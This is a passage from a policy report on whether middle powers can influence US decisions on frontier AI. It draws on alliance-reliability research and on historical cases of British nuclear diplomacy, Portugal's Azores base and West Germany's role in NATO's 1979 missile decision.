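The method also counts only interstate wars with at least 500 battle deaths within a year, so it leaves out the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which NATO activated its promise of mutual defence for the only time. Between 1945 and 2003, such wars tested only 19% of active defence alliances, compared with 53% in the earlier period. Treaties had also become vaguer. Most of the American bilateral pacts oblige each side to "act to meet the common danger", which leaves open whether it has to fight. Because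 a war that triggers five treaties appears in the data five times, the 43 cases contain much less information than 43 separate wars would.

For these reasons, 14% is a poor forecast of what the United States would do for an ally under attack, but this does not show that American promises are reliable. Storm suggests counting an alliance as reliable if it deters attack, but an alliance that has never been tested may have had no enemy that wanted to attack.

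Middle powers may learn more from the circumstances in which allies break their promises than from the overall rate. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds 2003), a study of treaties from 1816 to 1944, found that states were more likely to break a promise if their power, or the way they made policy, had changed since they signed. Major powers and non-democracies also broke more promises, which Leeds attributes to the milder consequences they face for reneging.

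Some researchers dispute the finding that democracies are more reliable allies. Nieman and Gibler argue that democracies look reliable because they tend to have peaceful surroundings, where nobody calls on them to fight. IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* likewise attributes reliability to a state's strategic situation and its opportunities to renege. If that is right, an ally learns little from its patron being a democracy and should look at what the patron would lose by letting it down.

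### How allies respond to doubt

*International reputation and alliance portfolios* finds that states with unreliable partners tend to form other alliances as insurance. Rivals can see these extra alliances and may be deterred by them, which would help explain why unreliable partners do not lead to many more conflicts.

A state hedges when it improves relations with its patron's rival in case the patron fails it, which is different from diversifying. The Strategist's *Australia and Japan are stewards of a wavering order* reports research finding that America's core allies have not hedged, though many commentators expected American allies to do so after President Trump talked of annexing Greenland and striking bargains with Russia and China.

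Ordinary citizens may be more willing to pull back from an unreliable ally. Leppo, in *Crafting Commitment*, surveyed South Koreans and found that an unreliable partner reduced their trust and their wish for military integration. South Korea is a hard test for any theory of hedging because it faces a nuclear-armed neighbour and has few other protectors. Ko (2026), in *Alliance Dilemmas under the Trump Administration*, analyses the country's choices through the two fears Snyder described.

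A patron's disloyalty to one ally does not necessarily alarm the rest. Henry argues from historical cases in *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence* that other allies will welcome it if they fear a wider war more than the consequences of the abandonment. Similarly, if the United States refused to supply one ally with an AI model that others thought dangerous, some of them might be relieved.

### How often alliances draw states into wars

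Snyder used "entrapment" broadly. Later writers often follow a 2011 article by the political scientist Tongfi Kim, *Why Alliances Entangle but Seldom Entrap States*. They use "entanglement" when an alliance draws a state into a conflict, and "entrapment" only when an ally's hawkish behaviour draws it in.

Entrapment in this narrow sense is rare partly because states anticipate it. RAND notes that the United States has allied with governments it considered reckless, but made its promises to them conditional. Across the world, states in conditional alliances have generally been less likely to start conflicts. The United States has also used military and economic aid to restrain allies, with mixed results.

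*The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (Beckley 2015), the largest study of American entanglement, examines 188 military disputes involving the United States between 1948 and 2010 to see how far alliance commitments drove American involvement. Beckley found some sign of this in 18 disputes, which belonged to five larger conflicts: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, Vietnam, Bosnia and Kosovo. He judged the evidence mixed even in those five, because American leaders had other reasons to act and limited their support for the ally.

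Lind (2016), in *Article Review 52*, makes three relevant objections to Beckley's study. One is that the study counts a case as entanglement only if the alliance pulled the United States away from its national interest, so it misses the alliance's influence on leaders who may have come to treat the alliance itself as a national interest. Lind quotes American officials who argued for fighting in Korea partly to keep the trust of NATO and Japan, yet Beckley's study classes Korea among the 170 disputes without entanglement.

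Beckley also closely examined only the 18 suspicious disputes. Lind suspects that examining the other 170 as closely would have revealed more cases, including the Berlin and Cuban missile crises. And the number of disputes is a poor measure of the danger, because the exceptions include a war as large as Vietnam.

Later work partly supports Lind. RAND saw concern for allies or reputation as a factor in three wars (Korea, Vietnam and Libya) and two Taiwan Strait crises. This list partly overlaps with Beckley's, and the differences come largely from how much weight each gives to worries about reputation.

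Counting wars can also miss how an alliance changes an ally's willingness to take risks. *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts* (Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay, 2013) starts from the familiar idea that a protected state takes more risks because its protector shares the losses. In the paper's model, this can prevent war, because an opponent backs down if it expects the protected state to fight. The alliance has then changed how both governments behave without a war occurring.

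In many of the conflicts that Beckley studied, American leaders were the main advocates of intervention and had to coax reluctant allies into joining.

Those allies often stayed out. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Article Review 112 on Divided Priorities* describes research on Vietnam arguing that allies frequently oppose their patron's interventions because an expensive war may leave the patron unable to protect them. Most allies offer little support. Japan, which greatly feared being pulled into American wars, avoided them and contributed far less to the alliance than the United States wanted.

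American allies found it much easier to stay out of the Vietnam War than to stop it. American planners argued that withdrawal would dismay the NATO allies, but those allies wanted the United States to keep out. A patron can therefore claim that a policy is needed to keep its allies' confidence even when those allies oppose it. Officials who say that the United States must build more powerful AI quickly to reassure its allies could be making the same mistake, and allies that want a slower pace would do well to say so publicly.

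### Whether an ally can hold a partner back

*To Concede or to Resist?* (Fang, Johnson and Leeds 2014) studies restraint most directly. It models a crisis with three players: a challenger that makes a demand, a target that must concede or resist, and the target's ally. The alliance affects both how much the challenger demands and how the target responds. The paper concludes that allies are well placed to influence both sides in ways that often lead to peace.

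A simplified example shows how the ally can change the target's decision. Suppose the target would lose 20 points by giving up a disputed island and 12 on average by fighting for it, so it will fight. Now suppose its ally will end the alliance if it fights. If the alliance is worth 5 points to the target, the total loss from fighting is 17, and the target still fights. If the alliance is worth 15, the loss rises to 27 and the target gives up the island.

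The outcome in this example depends on how much the restrained state values the alliance compared with what it has to give up. Great powers can often restrain small allies, which may depend on them for survival. A middle power trying to restrain the United States has to hope that the United States values their alliance more than what it would gain by going ahead.

Beckley found at least four cases in which alliances apparently kept the United States from escalating a conflict. That count is a minimum because his sample includes only disputes that took place, so it would miss any that allies prevented. For a middle power, it is the most relevant number in this literature because it concerns allies' influence on the United States, a leading AI state. In the other seven cases of restraint or avoidance that he lists, the United States held an ally back, went back on a commitment, or did both.

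Allies also make concessions on matters other than war, and these are closer to what middle powers want on AI. *The cost of security* (Johnson 2015) examines the foreign policy concessions that accompany military alliances. In Morrow's model the weaker state makes the concessions, so a government that wants its protector to change policy is asking for a concession in the opposite direction.

The terms of an alliance depend on more than each state's strength. Kim's *The Supply Side of Security* treats alliances as contracts in a market, where a state's bargaining power depends on the supply of policy concessions and military commitments. In his theory, it also matters whether the alliance faces strong domestic opposition, whether the leader supports it, and whether that leader is politically vulnerable. This fits Risse-Kappen's description of how Europeans used domestic pressure, but Kim derives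 it from theory rather than from a count of cases.

### Selection bias

An enemy is less likely to attack a country if it expects the country's allies to keep their promises, so the alliances that are tested in war tend to be the doubtful ones.

In a hypothetical set of 100 alliances, 80 are firm, with allies who would keep their promises 90% of the time, and 20 are doubtful, with allies who would do so 20% of the time. If enemies attacked all 100, allies would keep 76 promises. But if enemies attacked only 10 of the firm alliances and 10 of the doubtful ones, allies would keep 9 promises in the first group and 2 in the second, and a researcher who saw only these wars would report a rate of 55%.

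In practice, states do seem to look for weakness in their enemies' alliances. *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* examines pairs of states from 1816 to 2000 and uses large changes in an ally's military strength as a sign that its promise has become doubtful. The results are consistent with the idea that such changes encourage its partner's enemies.

Bias can also make allies look more influential than they are. States choose partners whose behaviour they expect to accept, so allied governments often act alike because they wanted the same thing from the start. Governments also tend not to ask for things they expect their patron to refuse. An ally that asks only for what its patron was ready to give can succeed every time without having any influence.

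Studies of disputes will undercount successful restraint by allies. When an ally privately talks its patron out of making a threat, there is no dispute to enter in a dataset. This is hard to correct statistically because researchers do not know how many such conversations took place.

### What carries over to AI

None of these samples includes a case closely resembling a middle power's attempt to change how its patron tests or releases AI models. The studies of reliability measure whether a state joined a war, and the studies of entanglement begin with a military dispute. The studies of crisis bargaining cover threats between governments, whereas companies make most decisions about frontier AI, under domestic law and over several years. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 would not appear in any of these datasets, even for an ally that lost access.

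The percentages are therefore almost no guide to whether the United States will keep supplying an ally with AI, but some of the reasons behind them apply more generally. Leeds found that states keep their promises less reliably when their power changes, and that major powers break more promises. The United States and China are both major powers, and a large lead in AI could change what either needs from its partners. An ally that secures access to models today should not assume that the bargain will survive such a change.

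Snyder thought that precise treaties ease the fear of abandonment, but the work of Leeds and colleagues does not show that precision makes a state keep its word. A government may sign a precise promise only when it already intends to keep it. A patron's refusal to put access or advance notice of releases in writing is therefore useful information about its intentions.

The logic of restraint also applies to AI, but its implications there are less encouraging. A patron may forgo a small military operation to keep an ally, but it would probably have to value the alliance far more to slow down a technology it considers decisive for its economy and security. The evidence is consistent with allies doing better when they ask for consultation or extra tests than when they ask for delay, but it cannot confirm this because the datasets do not record either kind of request.

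A closer comparison would be a patron's own weapons programme, where an ally shares the risks but has no vote on the design, the tests or the pace. There are too few such programmes to study statistically, but governments have released many of the records.

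## Case history: Britain and American nuclear policy, 1943 to 1963

Britain had a better chance than any other ally of influencing the American nuclear weapons programme. Its scientists helped build the first bomb, and for twenty years its prime ministers kept asking for a say in how the Americans tested their weapons and when they might use them. The US State Department's Office of the Historian has published many of the letters and minutes, so we can compare Britain's requests with what American officials already meant to do.

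### The consent clause, 1943 to 1948

Britain began with a scientific lead. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only one to ten kilograms of pure uranium-235. British research then helped persuade American officials that a bomb was feasible. By 1943, however, only the United States could afford the plants needed to make one, and it had begun withholding information from Britain.

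Churchill wanted British scientists back in the American bomb project, and the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) readmitted them. Britain and the United States also promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would agree on the work and allocate scarce materials. In return, Britain pooled its scientists with the Americans and let the US president decide what commercial benefits Britain could draw from atomic energy after the war.

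In July 1945, Britain consented to the use of the bomb against Japan. The Office of the Historian notes that the agreement required Britain's consent. Churchill supported the bombing, so nobody found out whether President Truman would have respected a refusal.

Once the Americans had working bombs, they needed British scientists much less. Roosevelt had also kept the agreement secret from Congress, so most members did not know what he had promised Britain when they passed the McMahon Act in 1946. The act stopped the government from sharing nuclear weapons information with other countries. When leading senators learned of the consent clause, they pressed the State Department to end it, and a new arrangement known as the modus vivendi did so in January 1948.

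Britain still had uranium that the Americans badly needed. In his *Statement by the Under Secretary of State* (1948), Robert Lovett told a congressional committee that Britain held about 3,200 tons of ore and that its negotiators had arrived with orders not to ship any of it. They went home midway through the talks to consult ministers and came back willing to give up most of the stockpile. The United States also got the entire output of the Belgian Congo for two years. In return, Britain got an exchange of technical information that Lovett described as "heavily loaded in our favor".

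This case fits poorly with the theory that junior partners win most when they hold something their patron cannot replace. Lovett's explanation is that the American negotiators told the British that no Western country would be safe if American bomb production slowed. Britain was also waiting for the Senate to approve Marshall Plan aid, and Arthur Vandenberg, one of the senators most troubled by the consent clause, chaired the committee responsible. Withholding the uranium would have hurt the Americans, but Britain depended too heavily on the United States to risk a quarrel.

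### Attlee's visit to Truman, December 1950

On 30 November 1950, days after Chinese forces had driven back the American-led army in Korea, Truman gave reporters the impression that he was considering using the bomb. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington. American officials expected him to ask that the United States consult Britain before using the bomb, and probably that it obtain Britain's consent. They advised Truman to stress how much he wanted to avoid using it, but to make no commitment that restricted the United States.

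Truman went further than his advisers recommended. Philip Jessup, an American ambassador at the talks, wrote in his *Memorandum for the Record* (1950) that the president promised not to consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether to put this in writing. Truman refused, saying that a man's word would be no better for being written down.

The promise lasted a day. Lovett reminded Truman how strongly senators had objected to the consent clause, and the president's advisers drafted a weaker sentence for the final communiqué, saying only that Truman wished to keep Attlee informed of developments. American officials then asked the British to delete the original promise from their minutes. Jessup recorded that the British deleted it from the copy they exchanged with the Americans but kept it in their own files.

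Attlee told the House of Commons that he was fully satisfied. According to the New Zealand Press Association's *Use of Atom Bomb*, *The Times* and many MPs were not fully satisfied. Attlee's government asked for consultation again in September 1951, which suggests it did not think it had a dependable promise.

Truman never used the bomb in Korea, but Attlee deserves little of the credit. Truman had not authorised its use before Attlee's visit, and his officials already wanted him to say that he hoped to avoid using it. Attlee could have threatened to withdraw British troops from Korea, but that would have badly damaged an alliance that Britain depended on. His only clear effect was on what Truman said in private on 7 December. The Americans would not put even a commitment to consult Britain in writing, although consultation constrains a patron much less than a veto does.

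### A British bomb and American missiles

Britain responded to the McMahon Act by building its own weapons. It tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in November 1957. In July 1958 Congress relaxed the law, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which lets them exchange weapon designs and nuclear materials.

The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had made the Americans keener to pool research with allies, and Eisenhower already thought the McMahon Act a mistake. Both help to explain the timing of the amendment. Britain got much more than other allies because the amended law allowed the US government to share weapon designs only with countries that had already made substantial progress on their own, and Britain's programme met that condition. Within a year the United States had also signed agreements with Canada, France, West Germany and three other allies,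 all of them more restricted.

The programme had also given Britain a reason to oppose limits on testing. RUSI's *A Very British Nuclear Conspiracy* explains that Britain needed to finish its hydrogen bomb tests before a moratorium made it politically impossible to continue. In August 1958, when Eisenhower was preparing to suspend American tests, Britain used its influence over American testing policy to get weapons data. Harold Macmillan, prime minister since 1957, told Eisenhower that he could accept a suspension "with a clear conscience" if the Americans supplied the information that British tests would otherwise have provided. Eisenhower agreed, and Macmillan replied that he was completely satisfied.

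Access made Britain dependent on the United States in a new way. In 1960 Britain cancelled its own long-range missile and planned to rely on Skybolt, a missile that the United States was developing for launch from bombers. In late 1962 the Americans decided to cancel Skybolt. According to a record of the talks that followed at Nassau, published by the National Security Archive (1962), Macmillan admitted that he had heard doubts about the missile from time to time but had assumed that rival firms or services were spreading them.

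Macmillan wanted a replacement and had no other supplier that could provide one soon, but he could threaten a public rift and perhaps the fall of a friendly government. Kennedy agreed to sell him Polaris, a missile launched from submarines. Britain's political importance to the United States got it a better weapon than the one it had lost, but Britain still depended on the same supplier. It gained no say in how the Americans designed or tested their own weapons.

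### Keeping the test ban talks alive

In March 1957, after the Bermuda conference, Eisenhower and Macmillan declared in their *Joint Statement* that they would continue testing nuclear weapons while keeping radiation low. A year later the Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests, which, according to the National Security Archive, put the United States under heavy political pressure. The three nuclear powers opened talks in Geneva in October 1958 and suspended their tests soon afterwards.

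The hardest problem was underground testing. Seismographs can detect an underground explosion, but in the 1950s experts often could not tell a small one from an earthquake. The United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviet government saw this as espionage and demanded a veto over each visit.

In Moscow in February 1959, Macmillan suggested to Khrushchev that they agree on a fixed number of inspections each year. The Soviet Union would not be able to veto inspections within that number, but it would know that there could not be many. Eisenhower complained that the idea made the West look weak on inspection. Macmillan insisted in his reply, enclosed in a *Note From Caccia to Herter*, that the purpose was to do away with the veto.

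The two men met that March. According to the American *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, the president thought it best to break off the talks over the veto and give up atmospheric tests unilaterally for as long as others did. Selwyn Lloyd, the British foreign secretary, argued that a breakdown would look bad around the world and proposed a recess. Christian Herter, an American official, added that India and others would probably take the matter to the United Nations. Eisenhower said he was inclined to agree to a recess. He still doubted the quota, because it might allow only 25 inspections a year when some 2,000 earthquakes could be mistaken for tests.

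By May, Eisenhower had changed his position. In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (1959), he said the United States was prepared to explore a quota of inspections. This change is the best evidence that Macmillan influenced American policy, because the record shows that Eisenhower first doubted Macmillan's idea and later took it up. Macmillan offered no payment and made no threat, but he had help from Khrushchev, whose negotiators had formally proposed a quota in the meantime. Eisenhower would have found it hard to reject a Soviet offer that his own ally had first suggested.

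British influence is less evident at Macmillan's meeting with Eisenhower in March 1960. Macmillan wanted a temporary halt to small underground tests, which a treaty could not yet police. The *Memorandum of Discussion* shows that the American paper was already close to British ideas when he arrived. Eisenhower had told opponents in his own government that a moratorium was the policy, and he was relieved that Macmillan had not come to sell him "the full Russian line". He may have settled on the moratorium partly because he knew what the British wanted, but the minutes do not show it. The test-ban talks stalled after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane that May.

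### What Christmas Island bought

The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and Kennedy came under pressure to do the same. He wanted to use Christmas Island, a British-controlled Pacific atoll. According to Time's *The Atom Test Quest*, he preferred it because it had two good runways, few neighbours and about 200 square miles of land, while the American test sites in the Marshall Islands were too small for the instruments and most of the equipment left there had rusted.

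In early 1962 the United States wanted to use British-held Christmas Island for nuclear tests. Macmillan offered the island in a letter to Kennedy on 5 January. In return, he hoped that British scientists could confirm the tests were justified, that Britain would be fully consulted before a decision to begin, and that the two countries would make a new joint approach to Khrushchev on disarmament. He warned that otherwise the arms race would go on indefinitely and nuclear weapons would spread to many more countries.

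In the same letter he gave up most of his leverage by writing that, whether or not Britain lent the island, it would feel "morally bound" to support Kennedy's decision to test. The *Memorandum Prepared by British Embassy* of 19 January went further, promising that neither government would obstruct tests the other judged necessary. It also suggested obscuring who would make the final decision. British officials had asked for a safety veto over individual explosions, mainly because of the weather, but the Americans would not subject their programme to another country's judgement.

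Macmillan's behaviour makes more sense if he feared damaging the alliance more than he feared the tests. In *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, the historian Richard Moore finds that ministers were very reluctant to resume testing and that neither the armed forces nor the scientists lobbied hard for it. He concludes that the real reason for resuming was political, to support the United States. Britain also gained use of the American site in Nevada for its own underground tests.

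On 8 February the two governments issued a *Joint Statement* (1962) that announced the use of the island and an appeal to Khrushchev. Macmillan got his diplomatic initiative, although a disarmament conference was due to open in Geneva in March anyway.

The decision to test remained Kennedy's. On 27 February, he wrote to Macmillan that all his senior advisers favoured resuming tests around 15 April, and that he planned to announce this in two days. Macmillan complained mildly about the short notice and asked Kennedy to delay the speech by a day or two, postpone the tests until 3 May and say that the two countries would propose a comprehensive test ban treaty.

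Kennedy put off the speech by a day and included the proposal for a treaty. The tests began on 25 April, ten days later than he had first planned but eight days earlier than Macmillan had asked. Macmillan may not have caused the ten-day delay, since Kennedy said in the speech that preparations would take until late April. In return for the use of the island, Britain got a joint appeal, some wording, and at most a short delay.

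### Seven inspections or three

In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev accepted inspections in principle and offered up to three a year. The Americans reduced their demand to seven. Macmillan argued in a letter to Kennedy on 16 March 1963 that the two sides were now too close to give up.

Macmillan considered a year in which seismographs record 25 unexplained shocks in the Soviet Union, one of them a secret test. If inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test, seven inspections give them a 7 in 25 chance of finding it. Macmillan noted that a series of tests would be easier to catch. The last column shows the chance of finding at least one of five tests among the 25 shocks, calculated as one minus the chance that every inspection goes to an earthquake.

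| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single test | Chance of catching at least one of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 28% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 71% |
| 3 | 12% | 50% |

A government that needed several tests to develop a weapon would therefore run a serious risk of being caught, even with only three inspections. Macmillan also thought the political damage from exposure would deter the Soviet Union. But Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and a 12% chance of catching a single test was hard to defend to senators.

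Macmillan suggested moving to about five inspections, letting unused ones carry over to the next year, and adding an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. He also suggested a summit, or sending Khrushchev an emissary such as Averell Harriman, a veteran American diplomat. Kennedy would not make an abrupt offer on the number of inspections or hold a summit just to settle it, and he disliked tying one difficult problem to another. But he liked the idea of a more flexible quota and proposed a joint letter to Khrushchev.

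On 15 April, the State Department sent the text to Moscow in its *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963). The text kept the American figure of seven, but mentioned a flexible quota and an agreement on the spread of weapons, and offered to send "very senior representatives" to Moscow. Kennedy had accepted Macmillan's suggestions about how to negotiate but left the American terms unchanged. Macmillan was not the only influence even on procedure, because neutral countries at Geneva had also proposed a flexible quota.

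Harriman and a British minister, Lord Hailsham, began talks in Moscow on 15 July. Ten days later the three countries had agreed on a treaty. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, so the dispute over inspections no longer prevented agreement.

### How much of the treaty was Macmillan's doing

Many commentators credit Macmillan with a crucial role in the 1963 test ban treaty, and he did press for a ban more persistently than either president. But he had wanted to ban all tests, and the treaty was closer to Eisenhower's proposal of April 1959, which was to ban atmospheric tests first and leave underground tests until later. After the treaty, testing moved underground, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on developing new weapons.

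Macmillan's pressure also does little to explain why agreement came in 1963. In August 1962 the United States and Britain had offered the Soviet Union a choice between a comprehensive treaty and one that allowed underground tests, and the Soviet Union had rejected both. Less than a year later it accepted a treaty much like the second. The main change was on the Soviet side. The missile crisis had brought the two sides close to war, and the Soviet Union was quarrelling openly with China. Kennedy had been watching the quarrel closely, as his reply to Macmillan shows, but in March he thought it would leave Khrushchev too busy for the test ban.

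Macmillan was pushing a president who already leaned toward a test ban treaty for his own reasons. Kennedy told him in February 1962 that he would cancel the atmospheric tests if the Soviet Union signed a properly safeguarded ban within six weeks. In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Domestic opposition, however, limited how far he could go.

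Public alarm over fallout helps to explain why the treaty banned all but underground tests, which release far less radioactive material. It explains the treaty's timing less well, because people had worried about fallout since the mid-1950s and both superpowers still tested in 1961 and 1962. Moore argues that at the height of the Berlin crisis, politicians and scientists worried more about the arms race than about fallout.

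Britain's contribution to the test ban was real but limited. In 1959 Macmillan and Lloyd helped keep Eisenhower from breaking off the test-ban talks, and in 1963 Macmillan helped send envoys to Moscow when Khrushchev turned out to be ready for a deal. Without Macmillan, the superpowers might still have reached the same treaty, but probably later and by a less direct route.

### Where AI is similar and where it differs

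Britain's scientific lead in the 1940s resembles the expertise of a government AI safety institute today, because each loses value as the stronger partner develops the same skills. The Quebec Agreement was also fragile because it depended on a president's personal commitment and Congress did not know about it. An ally whose right to test AI models comes from an American administration or company faces a similar risk if it has no support in Congress.

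A strong domestic AI model is the closest equivalent to the British bomb. The 1958 agreement suggests that such a model could help a country get better access to American technology. It could also change what the country wants. Britain resisted a halt to nuclear testing until it had the data it needed, and a French government with a stake in Mistral's success might likewise oppose rules that delayed Mistral's next model.

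Hosting a large data centre is somewhat like lending Christmas Island. The host has the most leverage before construction, when the developer still needs permission, and loses it by promising to cooperate whatever happens. But developers can usually build somewhere else, while Kennedy had few good alternatives for his tests that spring.

Other features of the case have no close counterpart in AI. Only the president could authorise the use of American nuclear weapons, so Attlee and Macmillan knew whom to persuade. An ally worried about frontier AI has to persuade several companies as well as the government. Large nuclear tests were also hard to hide, and even countries without nuclear weapons could help to monitor them, whereas a training run produces no fallout or seismic shock. Verifying a limit on AI development would be more like verifying a ban on small underground tests, a problem the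 negotiators of 1963 left unsolved.

Britain's position in the test-ban negotiations was also unusual. When Macmillan asked on 13 January 1963 to join the American talks with the Soviet Union, Kennedy agreed the same day. Britain was one of three nuclear powers in the Geneva negotiations, and a treaty needed its promise to stop testing as well. A middle power has no comparable promise to make on AI, so the United States and China would need another reason to include it.

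## Case histories: bases, missiles, port bans and test monitoring

Britain could promise to stop its own nuclear tests, which gave the superpowers a reason to include it in a treaty. Few other states could offer anything similar, but Portugal had an island air base that American forces used, West Germany had the land where NATO wanted to put missiles, New Zealand had harbours, and Sweden had seismologists. All four tried to change the nuclear powers' behaviour, Sweden as a neutral and the others as American allies.

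### Portugal and the Azores, 1961 to 1963

John F. Kennedy came to office in January 1961 intending to stop siding with Europe's colonial powers in Africa. His task force on the subject called Portuguese rule in Angola, Mozambique and Portuguese Guinea "intolerable". According to Rodrigues's *The United States and Portuguese Colonialism in 1961*, the task force also said that no short-term strategic considerations could justify the harm done by American silence. The main strategic consideration was the American air base at Lajes in the Azores, Portuguese islands in the Atlantic.

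Kennedy at first followed this advice. In March 1961, weeks after an armed revolt began in Angola, the United States voted with the Soviet Union for a Security Council resolution that called on Portugal to make reforms. It failed with five votes in favour and six abstentions. In June the United States voted for another, which passed. An American official quoted in Time's *United Nations Conscience v. Convenience* said the first vote had persuaded African and Asian governments that the Americans were sincere, so "We had to go along." The CIA was also supporting Holden Roberto, an Angolan rebel leader, according to the document list in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961–1963, Volume XXI, Africa*.

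António Salazar, Portugal's dictator, had few ways to put pressure on the United States, but the agreement that let American forces use the Lajes base in the Azores in peacetime expired on 31 December 1962. According to *Where the Atlantic Measured Power* (Nogueira, 2026), Salazar hoped to use the base to halt Kennedy's policy in Africa. The Americans expected him to try. In June 1962 Secretary of State Rusk called American interest in the Azores "the only lever" Portugal had for changing American policy in Africa (Rusk, 1962, *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Kennedy*).

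The expiry date helped Portugal because the United States had to ask for an extension. If the agreement had been permanent, Salazar would have had to break it, a hostile act against an ally he needed. Instead, he could delay signing without refusing. In *Memorandum of Conversation*, his record of a talk with Kennedy that September, the American ambassador, Elbrick, predicted that Portugal would stall. He thought the Portuguese knew they could play their "only trump card" just once, so they would probably grant short extensions while they watched how the United States voted at the United Nations.

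Kennedy asked for another study of alternatives to the base, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff had already made some, as Rusk had told him in a memorandum that May. The later *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* shows why none of the alternatives was attractive. Much of the traffic could go north through Newfoundland and Scotland, but twenty contingency plans for Africa and the Middle East relied on Lajes. Moving a single army division and its air support would require about 2,800 landings there in thirty days. Sending aircraft by a South Atlantic route instead would waste about half of their carrying capacity.

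Suppose that losing Lajes would have harmed the United States by 10 units a month until other routes were ready. If preparing those routes took two years, the loss would be 240 units, and the United States would be better off making any concession that harmed it less. If it took six months, the loss would be 60. Portugal's bargaining power therefore depended on both how useful the base was and how long it would take to replace. Salazar's position was weakening over time because longer-range aircraft needed the stop less. McNamara reported that landings fell from an average of 537 a month in the year to March 1962 to 442 a month over the following fifteen months.

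Portugal's clearest gain came on 24 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. American officials promised its foreign minister, Franco Nogueira, that neither the State Department nor the American mission to the United Nations would receive Holden Roberto, and that they would warn Portugal before changing this. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Nogueira asked whether this really required much effort, and the Americans replied that it did because it went against their usual practice. They would not close Roberto's office in the United States or stop private aid to Angolan refugees.

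Rusk wanted a same-day assurance that Portugal would not restrict the base during the crisis. Salazar authorised only a statement of solidarity at NATO that did not mention the Azores, according to CEI-Iscte's *Portugal and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, an account adapted from Rodrigues's work. It also says that from about that time the United States began to abstain on or oppose UN resolutions against Portugal, approved several sales of military equipment, and almost stopped criticising Portuguese colonialism in public. Rodrigues attributes much of this change to fear of losing the base. The missile crisis had strengthened the Pentagon's case for keeping it, because American forces used the Azores to watch Soviet submarines.

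The UN votes are the weakest evidence, because the resolutions were also getting harsher. Elbrick told the Portuguese in October that a UN committee had just produced one too extreme for the United States to support. An American government with no base in the Azores might have opposed it too. The promise about Roberto is harder to explain without the base. Portugal had asked for the promise, the lease was running out, and the Americans admitted they would not normally have agreed.

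Even so, Portugal could not push much further. In December Rusk told Kennedy that the United States must not become "a satellite of Portugal" for the sake of any base. McNamara thought losing the Azores would be very inconvenient for a time but that American forces could survive it, although he doubted the Joint Chiefs would agree. The White House's *Last conversation with the President before NATO meeting of December 1962* (1962) records that Kennedy approved Rusk's plan to threaten Portugal with stronger criticism.

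The agreement expired three weeks later, but the Americans stayed. Faria, in *As relações com os Estados Unidos*, describes their presence as purely de facto from 1962 until 1971, when, as Hansard (1973) confirms, the two governments made a new agreement. Salazar had kept his leverage by neither renewing the lease nor expelling the Americans. The softer American line also lasted. According to a U.S. State Department record, seventy countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on the Portuguese territories in December 1966, and the United States was one of thirteen that voted against it.

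Salazar wanted the United States to stop doing something, which it could do with little loss of money or military strength. The harm fell mainly on Angolans. A middle power that wants AI models tested for longer needs its patron to do more and to accept delay. But a country that hosts data centres could copy the expiry date by granting permits or power contracts for a few years at a time. Developers would see the risk and might build elsewhere, so this would work best for a country with unusually cheap power or a very good location.

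### West Germany and the missiles, 1977 to 1987

Unlike Portugal, which thought the United States was interfering too much, West Germany feared that it would do too little. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could hit Western Europe but not the United States. The superpowers were then negotiating limits on intercontinental missiles, which did not cover the SS-20. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, warned in a speech in London in October 1977 that this made the American guarantee to defend Western Europe less credible. If the Soviet Union threatened only Europe, an American president might hesitate to risk American cities by responding, a danger strategists called "decoupling".

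The Carter administration was not convinced at first that it needed new missiles in Europe. Documents in *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision* (Burr, 2009) show that American officials moved towards them largely to reassure West Germany. At a meeting in October 1978, one of the Americans said that the strategic situation had not fundamentally changed, only perceptions of it. Walter Stützle, a West German defence official, answered that "reality was changed".

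A review for Carter's National Security Council compared four options that summer. According to the review, leaving things as they were would be a "completely inadequate" response to German concerns, and deploying missiles without offering talks might badly damage relations with the Soviet Union. The review made no recommendation but found the fewest drawbacks in combining deployment with arms control. State Department officials added that West Germany needed arms control as political "cover" for accepting the missiles.

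Other Europeans wanted different things. British diplomats thought the West Germans had overreacted, and worried that arms control would become an excuse not to deploy. Norway's ambassador to NATO did not want new missiles to get in the way of negotiations. West Germany would accept additional land-based missiles only if other NATO countries did too, so that it would not be isolated.

In December 1979 NATO announced its dual-track decision. The United States would deploy 108 Pershing II launchers and 464 cruise missiles in Europe and offer the Soviet Union talks on limiting such weapons. West Germany later became the only host of the Pershings. The plan addressed both fears Snyder described. The missiles tied the United States more closely to Europe's defence, and the talks offered a way out of an arms race that would have put more nuclear weapons in Europe.

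Spohr Readman (2011), in *Conflict and cooperation in intra-alliance nuclear politics*, concludes from archives in several NATO countries that the decision owed most to Schmidt and that the United States "did not truly lead the process". This is a strong claim, since the United States owned all the missiles, but it fits the American papers. The officials who wrote them kept returning to what would happen if West Germany lost confidence, and in one paper from April 1979 they called this the greatest danger of failing to agree. West Germany had leverage because the United States depended on it indirectly. NATO's position in Europe would have been very hard to hold without it.

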